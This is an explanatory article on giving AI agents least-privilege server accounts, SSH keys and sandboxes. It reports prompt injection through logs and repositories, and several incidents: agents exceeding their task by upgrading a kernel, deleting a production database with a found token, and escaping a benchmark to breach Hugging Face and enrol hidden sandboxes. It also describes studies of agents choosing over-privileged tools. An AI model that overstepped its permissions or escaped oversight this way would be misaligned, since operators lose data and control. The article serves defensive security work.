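# Least-privilege server accounts and SSH certificates for AI agents that work on remote hosts

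## SSH, server accounts and least privilege

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and runs commands to carry out a task. Developers use agents to write and test code on their own machines. They also have agents release new versions, restart services and search logs for the cause of an error, and much of that work takes place on a remote host, which is a server the agent reaches over the network. The agent usually connects through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for logging in to another computer and running commands there over an encrypted connection.

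After logging in over SSH, an agent can do whatever the server allows its account to do. An account created for engineers or a release script often allows far more than one task requires. Least privilege is the principle that a program or user gets only the permissions its task needs. For an agent that works over SSH, this means reducing the account's permissions on the server.

### How an agent runs a command on a server

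*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work for a person by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. One common tool is a shell, the program that takes a line of text such as `ls /var/log`, runs it as a command and returns the output. When a developer types a request, the model produces text containing a command, and ordinary software passes the command to the shell and adds the output to the text that the model reads. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a command.

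A shell is a very general tool, because it gives the agent every command-line program on the machine, `ssh` included. To restart a web application on a server called app1, the model needs to produce just one line:

`ssh deploy@app1 'sudo systemctl restart webapp'`

Here `deploy` is an account on app1, `systemctl` is the command that starts and stops services on most Linux systems, and `sudo` runs a command with another account's privileges.

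The login behind that line usually rests on a key pair: a private key, which stays with the user, and a public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the private one. The developer creates both with the program `ssh-keygen`. In the setup that OpenBSD, the project behind the widely used OpenSSH software, documents for its client, the private key goes into a file such as `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, where `~` stands for the user's home directory. The developer then copies the public key to the server, as one line in the file `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` of the account that the key should open. The manual for the server program, OpenBSD's *sshd*, and its client counterpart together give this sequence for a login:

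1. The server sends its own public key, and the client compares it with the copy it stored earlier. A mismatch may mean that another machine is posing as the server.
2. The two sides agree on a shared session key and encrypt the rest of the session.
3. The client names the key pair it will use and proves that it has access to the private key. The private key itself never crosses the network.
4. The server checks that the matching public key may open the account.
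5. The server switches to the account's privileges, moves to its home directory and starts its shell. If the client sent a command, the shell runs that command and exits. Otherwise the user gets an interactive session.

Steps 3 and 4 show that the client can use a key, but not who or what is using it, so the server treats an AI agent with a developer's key as the developer. OpenBSD warns that a stolen key lets an intruder log in from anywhere in the world by default, and offers an option to restrict a key to particular addresses. An AI agent can also log in without reading the key file if it has access to ssh-agent, a program many developers run that holds private keys and answers the server's challenge on request.

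By default, SSH places no limit on the command in step 5. It passes the text to the account's shell, and the operating system's ordinary permissions determine what the command can do. An administrator can add restrictions to a key's line in `authorized_keys`, or replace the line with an SSH certificate, which is a public key that a trusted authority has signed together with an expiry time and other conditions. Any command that these restrictions allow still runs with the account's permissions.

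### Users, files and root

Linux identifies users by number. Every process (a running program) has a user ID, a group ID and a list of supplementary groups. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of these IDs from the process that started it. If an agent logs in as `deploy` and runs a script that starts a compiler, the compiler also runs as `deploy`. The IDs also help determine which other processes the compiler may stop.

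Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, three for each class of user: the owner, members of the group, and everybody else. Within each class the bits stand for reading, writing and executing. A log file might appear in a directory listing like this:

`-rw-r----- appsvc adm app.log`

The account `appsvc` owns the file and may read and write it, members of the group `adm` may read it, and other accounts have no access. According to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel applies only one set of permission bits: the owner's if the process has the owner's user ID, the group's if it doesn't but one of its groups matches, and otherwise the last three. For a directory, the execute bit means permission to pass through, and a process needs it on every directory along the path. So an account that must read `app.log` needs membership of `adm` and execute permission on those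 directories, but not administrator rights.

Root, the account with user ID 0, bypasses these checks. Linux divides root's powers into separate units called capabilities, one of which overrides file permissions. Even with that capability, root cannot execute a file on which nobody has an execute bit, but it can set the bit.

The usual bridge from an ordinary account to root is `sudo`. Its program file belongs to root and carries a set-user-ID mark, which makes the process run with root's user ID whoever starts it. The program then looks up its rules, normally in `/etc/sudoers`, and either runs the requested command or refuses. The guide *Understanding sudoers(5) syntax* gives the basic form of a rule as user, host, the identity to run as, and command. The broadest version for one account is:

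`deploy ALL=(ALL) NOPASSWD: ALL`

On any host where this line applies, `deploy` may run any command as any user without a password. By default, according to Sudo's manual, most users must first enter their own password. If an agent does not have the password, a person has to step in at the prompt. Teams use `NOPASSWD` to turn off the prompt because an unattended release script cannot enter a password. An agent that later takes over the script's account gets root access, even though nobody decided that it should.

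### Least privilege

According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the idea of least privilege entered the literature through Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders put unusual effort into security. Jerome Saltzer described the system's protections in a 1974 article and drew five design principles from them. A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The tutorial set out eight principles, including that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

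"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error to what the permissions allow. Having fewer privileged programs also reduces unintended interactions between them and leaves fewer to examine when somebody suspects misuse. The paper does not treat its design principles as absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs a careful review, which may find that the breach does not matter.

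Another principle in the same list, fail-safe defaults, is that access should start from nothing and be granted by explicit permission, rather than start from everything and be reduced by exclusion. If an administrator forgets an item on a list of permitted commands, something fails and somebody notices, but a gap in a list of forbidden commands can go unnoticed for years.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued in the tutorial that a file's permissions alone don't show whether a user can read the file. That also depends on whether the user can change those permissions, or change who may change them. An account with unrestricted `sudo` can do all of these things for every file on the machine.

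In May 2026, Singapore convened AI companies, academics and government safety institutes to produce guidance that restates the principle of least privilege for agents. The guidance, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that an agent's permissions depend on its current task and context, and change as the task changes. Any wider access should need explicit authorisation, so that an agent does not inherit whatever its owner granted at deployment. The guidance also calls for isolating the agent's execution, and recommends that deployers keep agents from running with excessive access to the host. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology goes further and recommends that deployers not let agents use administrator privileges at all. Least privilege for agents is not yet an enforceable rule.

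An agent's permissions need to depend on its current task because, unlike a phone app, it has no fixed purpose. An app's developer can declare the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check the declaration against the code. For an agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, there is only a request in ordinary language. If a user asks for a comment on issue 745 of a software project, the agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the next request is for a summary of the same issue, the agent only needs to read it. Nobody knows the right permissions before the request arrives, and deriving them automatically is an open research problem, especially when the agent has already read text from untrusted sources. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate agent for each task, which gets only the data the task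 requires and ceases to exist when the task ends.

A Unix account gives coarser control by comparison, because its permissions stay the same from one request to the next unless somebody changes them. But much server work is repetitive. Releasing an application involves the same few operations every week, so an administrator can list them in advance without predicting what a user will type.

### The example: one application on app1

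A small web application runs on the host app1 under its own account, `appsvc`, and keeps its data in a PostgreSQL database. A developer has an agent in a container, an isolated environment on a laptop. The agent has two duties, which are to release new versions of the application and to read its logs when something goes wrong. It can use a private key to log in to the `deploy` account on app1. The `sudo` configuration there includes the rule quoted above, so `deploy` can run any command as root without a password.

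| Duty | What the duty requires | What `deploy` can do |
|---|---|---|
| Install a new version | Write to the application's release directory | Write to any file on app1 |
| Put it into service | Restart one service | Start, stop, replace or remove any service |
| Read the logs | Read the application's log files | Read every file, including passwords and private keys |

Suppose the application's database password is in a settings file that only `appsvc` may read. If the agent tries to print the file as `deploy`, the kernel denies access, but the same command works with `sudo`. On a default Debian or Ubuntu installation, the agent doesn't need the password, because `sudo -u postgres psql` opens the local PostgreSQL server as the database administrator, who can drop every table. The agent could also add a new key to root's `authorized_keys` file, and that key would keep working after the developer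 had removed the `sudo` rule and closed the `deploy` account.

### Harm with valid access

The key is genuine and the `sudo` rule permits the command, so none of this requires a break-in. An agent with such access can do harm in three ways.

An agent can mistakenly delete more than it was asked to. For example, a developer might ask it to delete old releases because the disk is full, and the agent might write a script in which the variable that should hold a release's name is empty. The script then deletes the directory that contains all the releases. If the agent has root's permissions, a slightly different mistake could delete the database files too.

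The agent can follow instructions that somebody planted in text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an old weakness in computers, which store code and data in the same memory and sometimes treat data as code. A language model receives both the developer's request and the contents of a log file as text, and either can steer what it does next. On app1, the danger lies in reading logs, a duty that looks harmless. Web applications commonly log parts of each incoming request, such as the address a visitor asked for, so any stranger can put a sentence into that address and the agent will read it in the logs.

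Filtering out such instructions is hard because agents are useful partly because they follow instructions they find along the way. An agent asked to summarise one issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but agents lack good ways to tell where text came from. The same survey examines eleven real attacks on agentic systems and finds that several violated least privilege, including one that leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin.

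An agent can also pursue its assigned goal by means nobody approved. Suppose a release fails because the application's database account lacks the right to alter a table. The developer would want to know about that, but an agent told to get the release out might use root to become the database administrator and grant the right itself, or disable the check that stopped the release. The release would then succeed, with no attacker involved and every command working as the agent intended.

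Better training of the model can make all three rarer, but Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that it can provide a guarantee. If a model correctly refuses an unauthorised action 99 times in 100, an attacker can still look for the remaining case. With file permissions, the kernel always refuses `deploy` access to a file that belongs to `appsvc` alone, whatever led to the command, provided that `deploy` has no route to root. But permissions don't check whether an allowed action is harmful. If `deploy` may install new versions, app1 will accept a faulty or malicious version from the agent just as it would a good one.

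## Why isolating the agent's own machine leaves the server exposed

The container on the developer's laptop is one kind of client-side isolation, which means a sandbox, container or virtual machine that limits the agent on the machine where it runs. It can stop a mistaken command from wiping the developer's home directory, but it doesn't change what `deploy` may do on app1.

### How a coding-agent sandbox works

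According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, is off by default. Once a developer turns it on, the operating system limits every shell command the agent runs and every process those commands start. On macOS the limits come from Seatbelt, a built-in framework. On Linux they come from bubblewrap, a program that starts other programs with a restricted view of the machine.

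Sandboxed commands can write only to the project's working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added. Even there, they cannot change Claude Code's own settings or the project's Git hooks, because a command that edited those files could get itself wider access later. The default for reading is much looser. Commands can read almost the whole computer, including private keys in `~/.ssh`, and there is no built-in list of credentials to protect. A developer who wants to hide them has to add a rule, such as this one from Anthropic for a project's settings file:

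```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] }
  }
}
```

It blocks reads of the home directory except for the project itself.

A sandboxed command also has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no outside connection. It connects through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, and environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` point programs to that proxy. The proxy checks each connection's hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. By default it does not decrypt traffic, so it checks a connection's destination but not its contents.

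Network limits and file limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could read a private key and send it away. Without file limits, it could alter a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

Several of Claude Code's tools work outside this boundary. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so the `denyRead` setting above does not stop the Read tool from opening a key. Local MCP servers, helper programs that give the agent extra tools, run with the developer's full access, as do commands listed in `excludedCommands`. Unless the developer has disabled retries, the agent may retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. In most modes, this requires a prompt or an automatic review first. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic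 recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but with stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands start with no network access and can write only to the current workspace. But if a developer turns on the network and not the filtering proxy, commands can connect anywhere. With the proxy on, Codex blocks private network addresses unless the developer lists the exact address, which would matter if app1 were on an internal network. OpenAI's *Permissions* adds that MCP servers and approved exceptions have separate controls, and that the domain rules "do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy", which is also true of Claude Code's list.

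### One command, from the laptop to app1

The command from the example, `ssh deploy@app1 'sudo systemctl restart webapp'`, fails in Claude Code's built-in sandbox even if app1 is on the list of allowed hosts. Plain `ssh` ignores the proxy variables and tries to connect directly, but the sandbox gives it no network to use. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a catalogue of such failures, notes that `ssh` stops at "Could not resolve hostname", before it uses any key.

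This is a side effect of how `ssh` connects, not a rule about servers. On Linux, Claude Code sends Git's SSH connections through the proxy, and they work once the host is allowed. An agent that copied Git's connection settings into a plain `ssh` command could presumably reach app1 the same way.

Anthropic's documented fix for tools like `ssh` is to exclude the command from the sandbox, after which it runs with the developer's full access. The obvious entry, `ssh *`, is a bad choice because it covers every host and an agent could use `ssh`'s `ProxyCommand` option to run any command on the laptop. Excluding a single script is safer, provided that the agent cannot edit the script.

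The developer in the example has taken the other route and put the whole agent in a container, with a firewall that permits connections to app1 on port 22, the usual SSH port. The restart command then passes five checks:

1. Claude Code compares the text of the command with its permission rules. The developer wants unattended releases, so the rules allow it.
2. The container's file system determines whether `ssh` can read the private key.
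3. The firewall compares the destination address and port with its list, and lets the connection open.
4. The SSH server on app1 checks the key and starts a shell as `deploy`.
5. On app1, `sudo` looks up its rule for `deploy`, which permits everything, and `systemctl` runs as root.

The first three checks take place on the laptop and end once the connection opens. From then on the traffic is encrypted, so the firewall would pass a command that deletes the database just as it passes a restart. The container's other limits don't apply to the shell on app1, because the laptop's kernel enforces them only on processes in the container and their children. That shell is a child of the SSH server on app1 and runs under a different kernel.

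Only the first check involves the wording of the command, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Alderson's *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* describes an agent that may run only builds and `go test`, which runs a project's tests. The agent can still write a test that deletes the home directory and then run it. Similarly, a rule that allows only `ssh deploy@app1 ./release.sh` restricts very little if the agent can change `release.sh`.

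The login also weakens the limits on the laptop. Suppose the firewall blocks every outside host except app1 and the service that runs the model. The agent can still copy the project's source code to app1 and upload it from there, where app1's network rules apply instead. SSH's port forwarding, which is on by default, also lets programs in the container use app1 as a relay to other hosts. The agent can therefore reach any host that app1's outbound rules allow, even if the firewall blocks that host.

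### Reach as a formula

An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or run, locally and through every credential it can use. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* lists the starting material: code that an agent generates can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. Each credential then adds whatever its account permits somewhere else, and that may include more credentials. As a formula:

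R₀ = L

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₖ)

L is what the agent can do on its own machine. The credentials c₁ to cₖ are all those it can use once it has Rₙ. The agent can use a credential if it can connect to a host that accepts it and can either read the credential or have another program sign with it. P(c) is what the account behind credential c permits. The sign ∪ joins sets, so anything that appears twice counts once. The step repeats until it adds nothing new, and the result is the agent's reach.

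Suppose the developer first built the container with no firewall and mounted the whole home directory inside it. That directory holds the key for `deploy`, a key for a staging server, and a token for a cloud account. Later the developer adds the firewall and limits the container to one project directory and one key.

| Part of the formula | Container built in a hurry | Tightened container |
|---|---|---|
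| L, files on the laptop | The developer's whole home directory | One project directory |
| Credentials usable at the start | Key for `deploy`, key for staging, cloud token | Key for `deploy` |
| P(key for `deploy`) | Everything on app1, as root | Everything on app1, as root |
| Credentials readable on app1 | The database password and every private key stored there | The same |

The tightening was worthwhile because it removed the staging server and the cloud account from the agent's reach, unless app1 stores credentials for them. It did not change the two rows about app1. Replacing the container with a virtual machine would strengthen the boundary around L but would not change those rows either. Alderson recommends disposable virtual machines for coding agents but concedes that such a machine "does not rule out privilege escalation via a remote host it has access to".

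Reducing P, by giving `deploy` only the permissions its two duties require, would also stop the agent from opening the settings file that contains the database password. Most of the last row would disappear too, and repetition would then have little effect.

P(c) has to describe what the account can actually do, which may be more than its owner believes. Alderson imagines an agent in a well-restricted container with a login that is nominally just for a PostgreSQL staging database. If somebody has made that login a superuser, as Alderson often sees, the agent can use the database command `COPY … FROM PROGRAM` to run operating-system commands on the database server.

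### A key the agent can use but not copy

A common precaution is to keep the private key out of the container and let the coding agent use it through ssh-agent. McCanna, in *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets*, recommends this over letting the coding agent read the key file. The developer loads the key into ssh-agent on the laptop with `ssh-add`. ssh-agent listens on a Unix socket, a special file that programs on one machine use to exchange data, and puts the socket's path in the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. The developer makes the socket available inside the container.

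Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* specifies the messages that pass through the socket. A client such as `ssh` can request a list of the public keys for which ssh-agent holds private keys. To log in, the client sends one of those public keys and the data to sign, and ssh-agent returns a signature. The protocol defines no request that returns a private key, so the AI agent cannot print the key, leak it into a log or send it to another machine.

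The AI agent can still log in to app1 whenever the ssh-agent socket is available. OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* manual warns that although only the current user can access the socket, it is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". By default, ssh-agent keeps keys indefinitely, and `ssh` uses them automatically. A similar risk arises when users forward access to ssh-agent to a server. An attacker who controls that server has "full use of the keys", according to Miller's *SSH agent restriction*. In the formula, a key available through ssh-agent still counts as usable, and P(c) stays the same.

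Anthropic's sandbox announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, promises that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". This promise is about copying the keys, and it depends on the network limits because sandboxed commands can read the key file with the default settings. It does not prevent a login to app1 from an excluded command or from a container that permits the connection.

Preventing copies of the key is still useful. Each signature covers the identifier of one session, so nobody can reuse it for a later login. The developer can stop new logins by removing the key from ssh-agent, without having to replace it on every server as they would after a theft. On app1, though, this protection may not last beyond the first login, because the agent can use root to add its own key.

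ssh-agent can delete a key after a set number of seconds or require the user to confirm each signature. Miller points out that few people use confirmation and that the prompt does not show which server the login is for. If an AI agent logged in many times an hour, the user would also start confirming out of habit. Anthropic built its sandbox partly because people who keep clicking "approve" stop reading what they approve, and found that the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use.

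Since OpenSSH 8.9, a key can also carry a list of permitted destinations. If the key is added with `ssh-add -h deploy@app1`, ssh-agent signs only for logins to that account on that server. Keys have no such restriction by default, according to OpenBSD's `ssh-add` manual. For a key that opens several servers, the restriction reduces the number of accounts the AI agent can use, but it cannot limit what the AI agent does as `deploy`. The data that ssh-agent signs includes the session identifier and account name but no command, because the client sends the command only after the login has succeeded.

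Claude Code's sandbox can also block the socket. On macOS, a developer can permit individual sockets by name. On Linux, an optional filter blocks all sockets, and the setting that turns it off allows access to every socket the sandbox exposes. These may include the socket that controls Docker, a program for running containers. A command could use that socket to start a container with access to the laptop's whole disk.

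### When client-side isolation is enough

Client-side isolation can reduce more than local damage. It can withhold credentials and block hosts, and either measure removes a whole account from the formula. That is enough for much of what coding agents do. An agent that fixes a bug and runs the tests needs no server, and if its container holds no credentials and has no route to app1, its reach is L. Codex's cloud version, for example, makes secrets available while a setup script prepares the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work.

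Isolation can also be enough when a program outside the sandbox checks each operation. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a restricted credential for a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that Git is pushing to the branch configured for the session, and only then attaches the real GitHub token. A push to any other branch fails, even if the token would permit it.

That works because the proxy can read the Git request. A proxy that only attaches a credential provides much less protection. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token and have its proxy substitute the token in outgoing requests. As with ssh-agent, the agent cannot copy the token but can do everything the token permits. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment therefore treats permissive credentials for an allowed domain as a separate risk. The substitution works only for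 web requests, because the proxy has to decrypt a request to insert the token and cannot decrypt SSH.

In one other case, the agent does have a login, but the team could lose everything that login gives access to without serious harm. This might be true of a test server that holds no real data or other credentials, has no route to important systems and is rebuilt every night.

app1 fits none of these cases. It holds live data and, as the developer has set things up, both of the agent's duties require a login. Withholding the key or blocking the host would remove the danger and end the work as well. The container can keep the staging key and the cloud token away from the agent, but only a change on app1 can stop `deploy` from acting as root.

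## What agents have done with credentials that allowed too much

The `sudo` rule on app1 would let an agent wreck the server, but that doesn't mean an agent would. Recorded incidents show what agents have done with similar permissions, often with no attacker involved.

### An upgrade nobody asked for

In September 2024 Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to log in to a desktop computer from a laptop but didn't know the desktop's network address. He asked an agent to find the machine and connect to it over SSH with his username. The agent was a simple program that let Anthropic's model Claude run shell commands and read their output.

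By Shlegeris's account, the agent found the desktop and logged in, which was all he had asked for. But he had walked away, and the agent kept running. It inspected the system and began to upgrade the software, including the Linux kernel. When the desktop still wasn't using the new kernel, the agent edited the settings of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris had come back by then and let it continue because it amused him, and afterwards the computer no longer booted.

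The agent had logged in to an account that could use `sudo`. Upgrading a kernel and changing the boot loader require root, but connecting to the machine does not. Without `sudo`, the upgrade would have failed at the first command, and the agent could have damaged little beyond the account's own files.

### A token meant for domain names

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's servers.

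Nobody had given the agent a credential to delete a volume. It searched for one and, in a file unrelated to its task, found an API token, a string that authorises a program's requests to a service. The agent guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Its request deleted the production volume in nine seconds, along with the backups Railway stored on it.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names, but the token also permitted every other operation on the Railway account. Neither that purpose nor the staging task required permission to delete a production volume. The agent could therefore delete one with a token that nobody had meant it to use, and PocketOS did not know that the token allowed this.

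Railway recovered the data within a few days. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the agent had used an older interface that lacked Railway's usual delay before a deletion becomes final, and that the company had since added the delay there. The delay gives a customer time to undo a mistake, but a token with full permissions can still request the deletion.

A broad token also makes prompt injection more damaging. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack in which text in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's issues needs two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would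 have prevented the attack, but it would have stopped the agent from fixing a failing build in its next task. This is one reason people issue broad tokens. The paper also cites a vendor's finding that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

### 136 keys in one place at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agent's task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. The company infers that the agent expected to find the benchmark's solutions at Hugging Face and tried to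 steal them, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report on the incident describes the actions as an unintended result of its models trying to solve the evaluation.

After escaping its test environment, the agent got its own code running on a Hugging Face server that processes datasets. Much of its later progress came from credentials it found. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives this sequence for the evening of 11 July:

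| Time (UTC) | What the agent used | What it permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 17:33 | Temporary cloud credentials | Listing the company's cloud networks, clusters and gateways from outside |
| 19:59 | A fixed database credential from the server's environment | Access to an internal database |
| 20:23 | Access to one stored secret | Reading 136 production keys |
| 21:23 | One of those keys, for the company's private network | Adding machines to that network |
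| 22:43 | A shared credential for an internal connector | Administrator rights across the environment |

By 19:53 the agent had also become root on 11 of the underlying machines by starting containers with the host's disk mounted inside. It didn't need root on the hosts or a collection of production keys to process a dataset.

According to the security company SecureLayer7, the stored secret held both the network key and the connector's credential, so the agent got both by reading it once. The agent also obtained a private key that signed identity tokens. With that key it could make a valid token whenever it needed one, so the tokens' short lifetimes did not limit its access.

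The network key came from Tailscale, a service that joins machines in different places into one private network. Hugging Face used the key to add machines that ran automated tests. Tailscale (2026) explains that the key was reusable, so the agent could copy it to outside sandboxes and enrol them with log reporting switched off. Each enrolled sandbox received the same access as a test machine. Over several days, the agent enrolled 181 of its own short-lived sandboxes, each with a random name.

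A single-use key is enough to add a test machine, and Tailscale recommends such keys where a company needs a stored key at all. Where the cloud provider supports it, the machine can instead prove its identity to the provider and receive a short-lived credential, which leaves no permanent key to steal. Tailscale sells some of the products it recommends, but the case for single-use keys doesn't depend on those products.

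noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the connector's credential was too powerful because somebody had mistakenly put its account in `system:masters` on several internal clusters. This group has full administrator rights in Kubernetes, the software that manages containers across many machines. noze considers this one line of configuration more useful to the agent than all the previously unknown software flaws it exploited. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* argues instead that no single weakness made the intrusion work, and that agents have made it easier to find a sequence that joins several. The order of events supports Delinea's view, because the agent had to break into a server and read the stored secret before it could use the misconfigured account.

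Without the stored secret, the agent would have had to find another way into the private network and the other clusters, though narrower credentials would not have fixed the flaws that first let it in. According to the timeline's summary, the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmark. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

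### A stored SSH key, used within four minutes

On 10 May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an attacker breaking into an internet-facing server that ran marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. Clark (2026) concludes in *AI agent at the wheel* that an AI agent carried out the steps after the break-in. Nobody has published the attacker's instructions to the agent, but the commands suggest a search for credentials and valuable data.

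The intruding agent took two cloud credentials from the marimo server. At 19:26:52 UTC, it used one to request an SSH private key from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for storing credentials. Three minutes and 38 seconds later, it used that key to log in to a bastion, a server through which users reach machines on an internal network.

Over the next two minutes the agent ran eight short sessions. It searched the `deploy` account's home directory for keys and settings files, and printed `~/.pgpass`, a file where PostgreSQL users can save passwords. It used the password there to log in to an internal database as the user `app`, listed the tables, and copied the contents of the `credential` table. At 19:32:23, 113 seconds after the first login, it requested the full contents of six tables.

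Three permissions look unnecessary. The cloud credentials on the marimo server gave access to an SSH key for the bastion, which a server for running Python code would rarely need. The SSH key worked from six Cloudflare addresses, although OpenSSH can restrict a key to known addresses. The bastion held a database password, although a bastion can pass a user's connection to a database without having the password. The agent used the SSH key so soon after fetching it that an expiry time would have helped only if the key had already expired in storage.

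None of the commands Clark quotes uses `sudo`. The agent copied the database using an ordinary account that could read a saved password. Removing root from `deploy` on app1 would therefore not be enough if `deploy` could still read the database password.

Clark's evidence that an AI agent wrote the commands is circumstantial but fairly strong. One block of commands arrived within a rapid series from several addresses and begins with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". The commands also put separators between results and shorten long output, which suits a model that must read the results before choosing its next step. The agent requested a table named `credential`. It seemed to expect the database of the application Langflow, but no released version of Langflow has that table. A script written in advance for a known target would probably not contain that guess.

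### How often agents choose more permission than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) used 544 simulated scenarios to measure how readily agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, which these incidents don't show. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with wider ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario the agent must change an employee's manager. It can use the standard personnel system, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

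The team generated the scenarios with software and had two AI models judge whether each tool was sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded any scenario in which an ordinary tool could not do the job or the difference in permissions was unclear. During a test, the agent has five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeds. Tools with broader permissions always work the first time.

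The paper defines an over-privileged choice formally. Let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t, and let Uᵢ be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i. Choosing tool h at step i is over-privileged if

∃ l ∈ Uᵢ such that p(l) < p(h).

The scoring counts a choice of tool when a tool with less privilege was still available and would have worked. It treats an ordinary tool as available until the agent has tried it once. The main result is the share of scenarios in which the agent makes at least one such choice.

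Six of the 11 models chose a wider tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which chose a wider tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Several models had some of their highest rates on infrastructure tasks, the category closest to work on a server. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, reached 46.4% on these tasks.

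Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the rate. After one such course of training, it fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for a Ministral model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for a Qwen model, although both refused far more harmful requests than before. The training may not have covered this behavior, because using an administrator's tool for a legitimate task doesn't involve a harmful request. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better and lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%.

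In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. Seven of them had also been in the original study:

| Model | Original study | Repeat | Repeat, any use of a wider tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
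| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Three of the eight models exceeded 30% in the repeat, so the figure of six in 11 depends on which models the researchers test and how they run them. Llama's rate differed most. In the repeat, it often called a nonexistent tool after an error, which ended the test before it could choose a tool with wider access.

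The last column shows a weakness in the original measure. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, the measure no longer counts its use of a wider tool, even though retrying an ordinary one would have succeeded. Kimi K2.5 appears cautious by the original measure but used a wider tool in 87.3% of scenarios, usually after trying the ordinary tools and giving up on them.

Without the errors, Qwen3-8B used a wider tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. A similar pattern on app1 would make failed releases the riskiest moments, because an agent whose command fails under `deploy` can retry it with `sudo`. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This kept its privileges low but left about 80% of the tasks unfinished.

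Parkinson and colleagues also tried telling the agents to prefer the least privilege and labelling each tool with its privilege level. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a wider tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used a wider tool in 39.3% of them. They conclude that such information can complement enforcement outside the model but cannot replace it.

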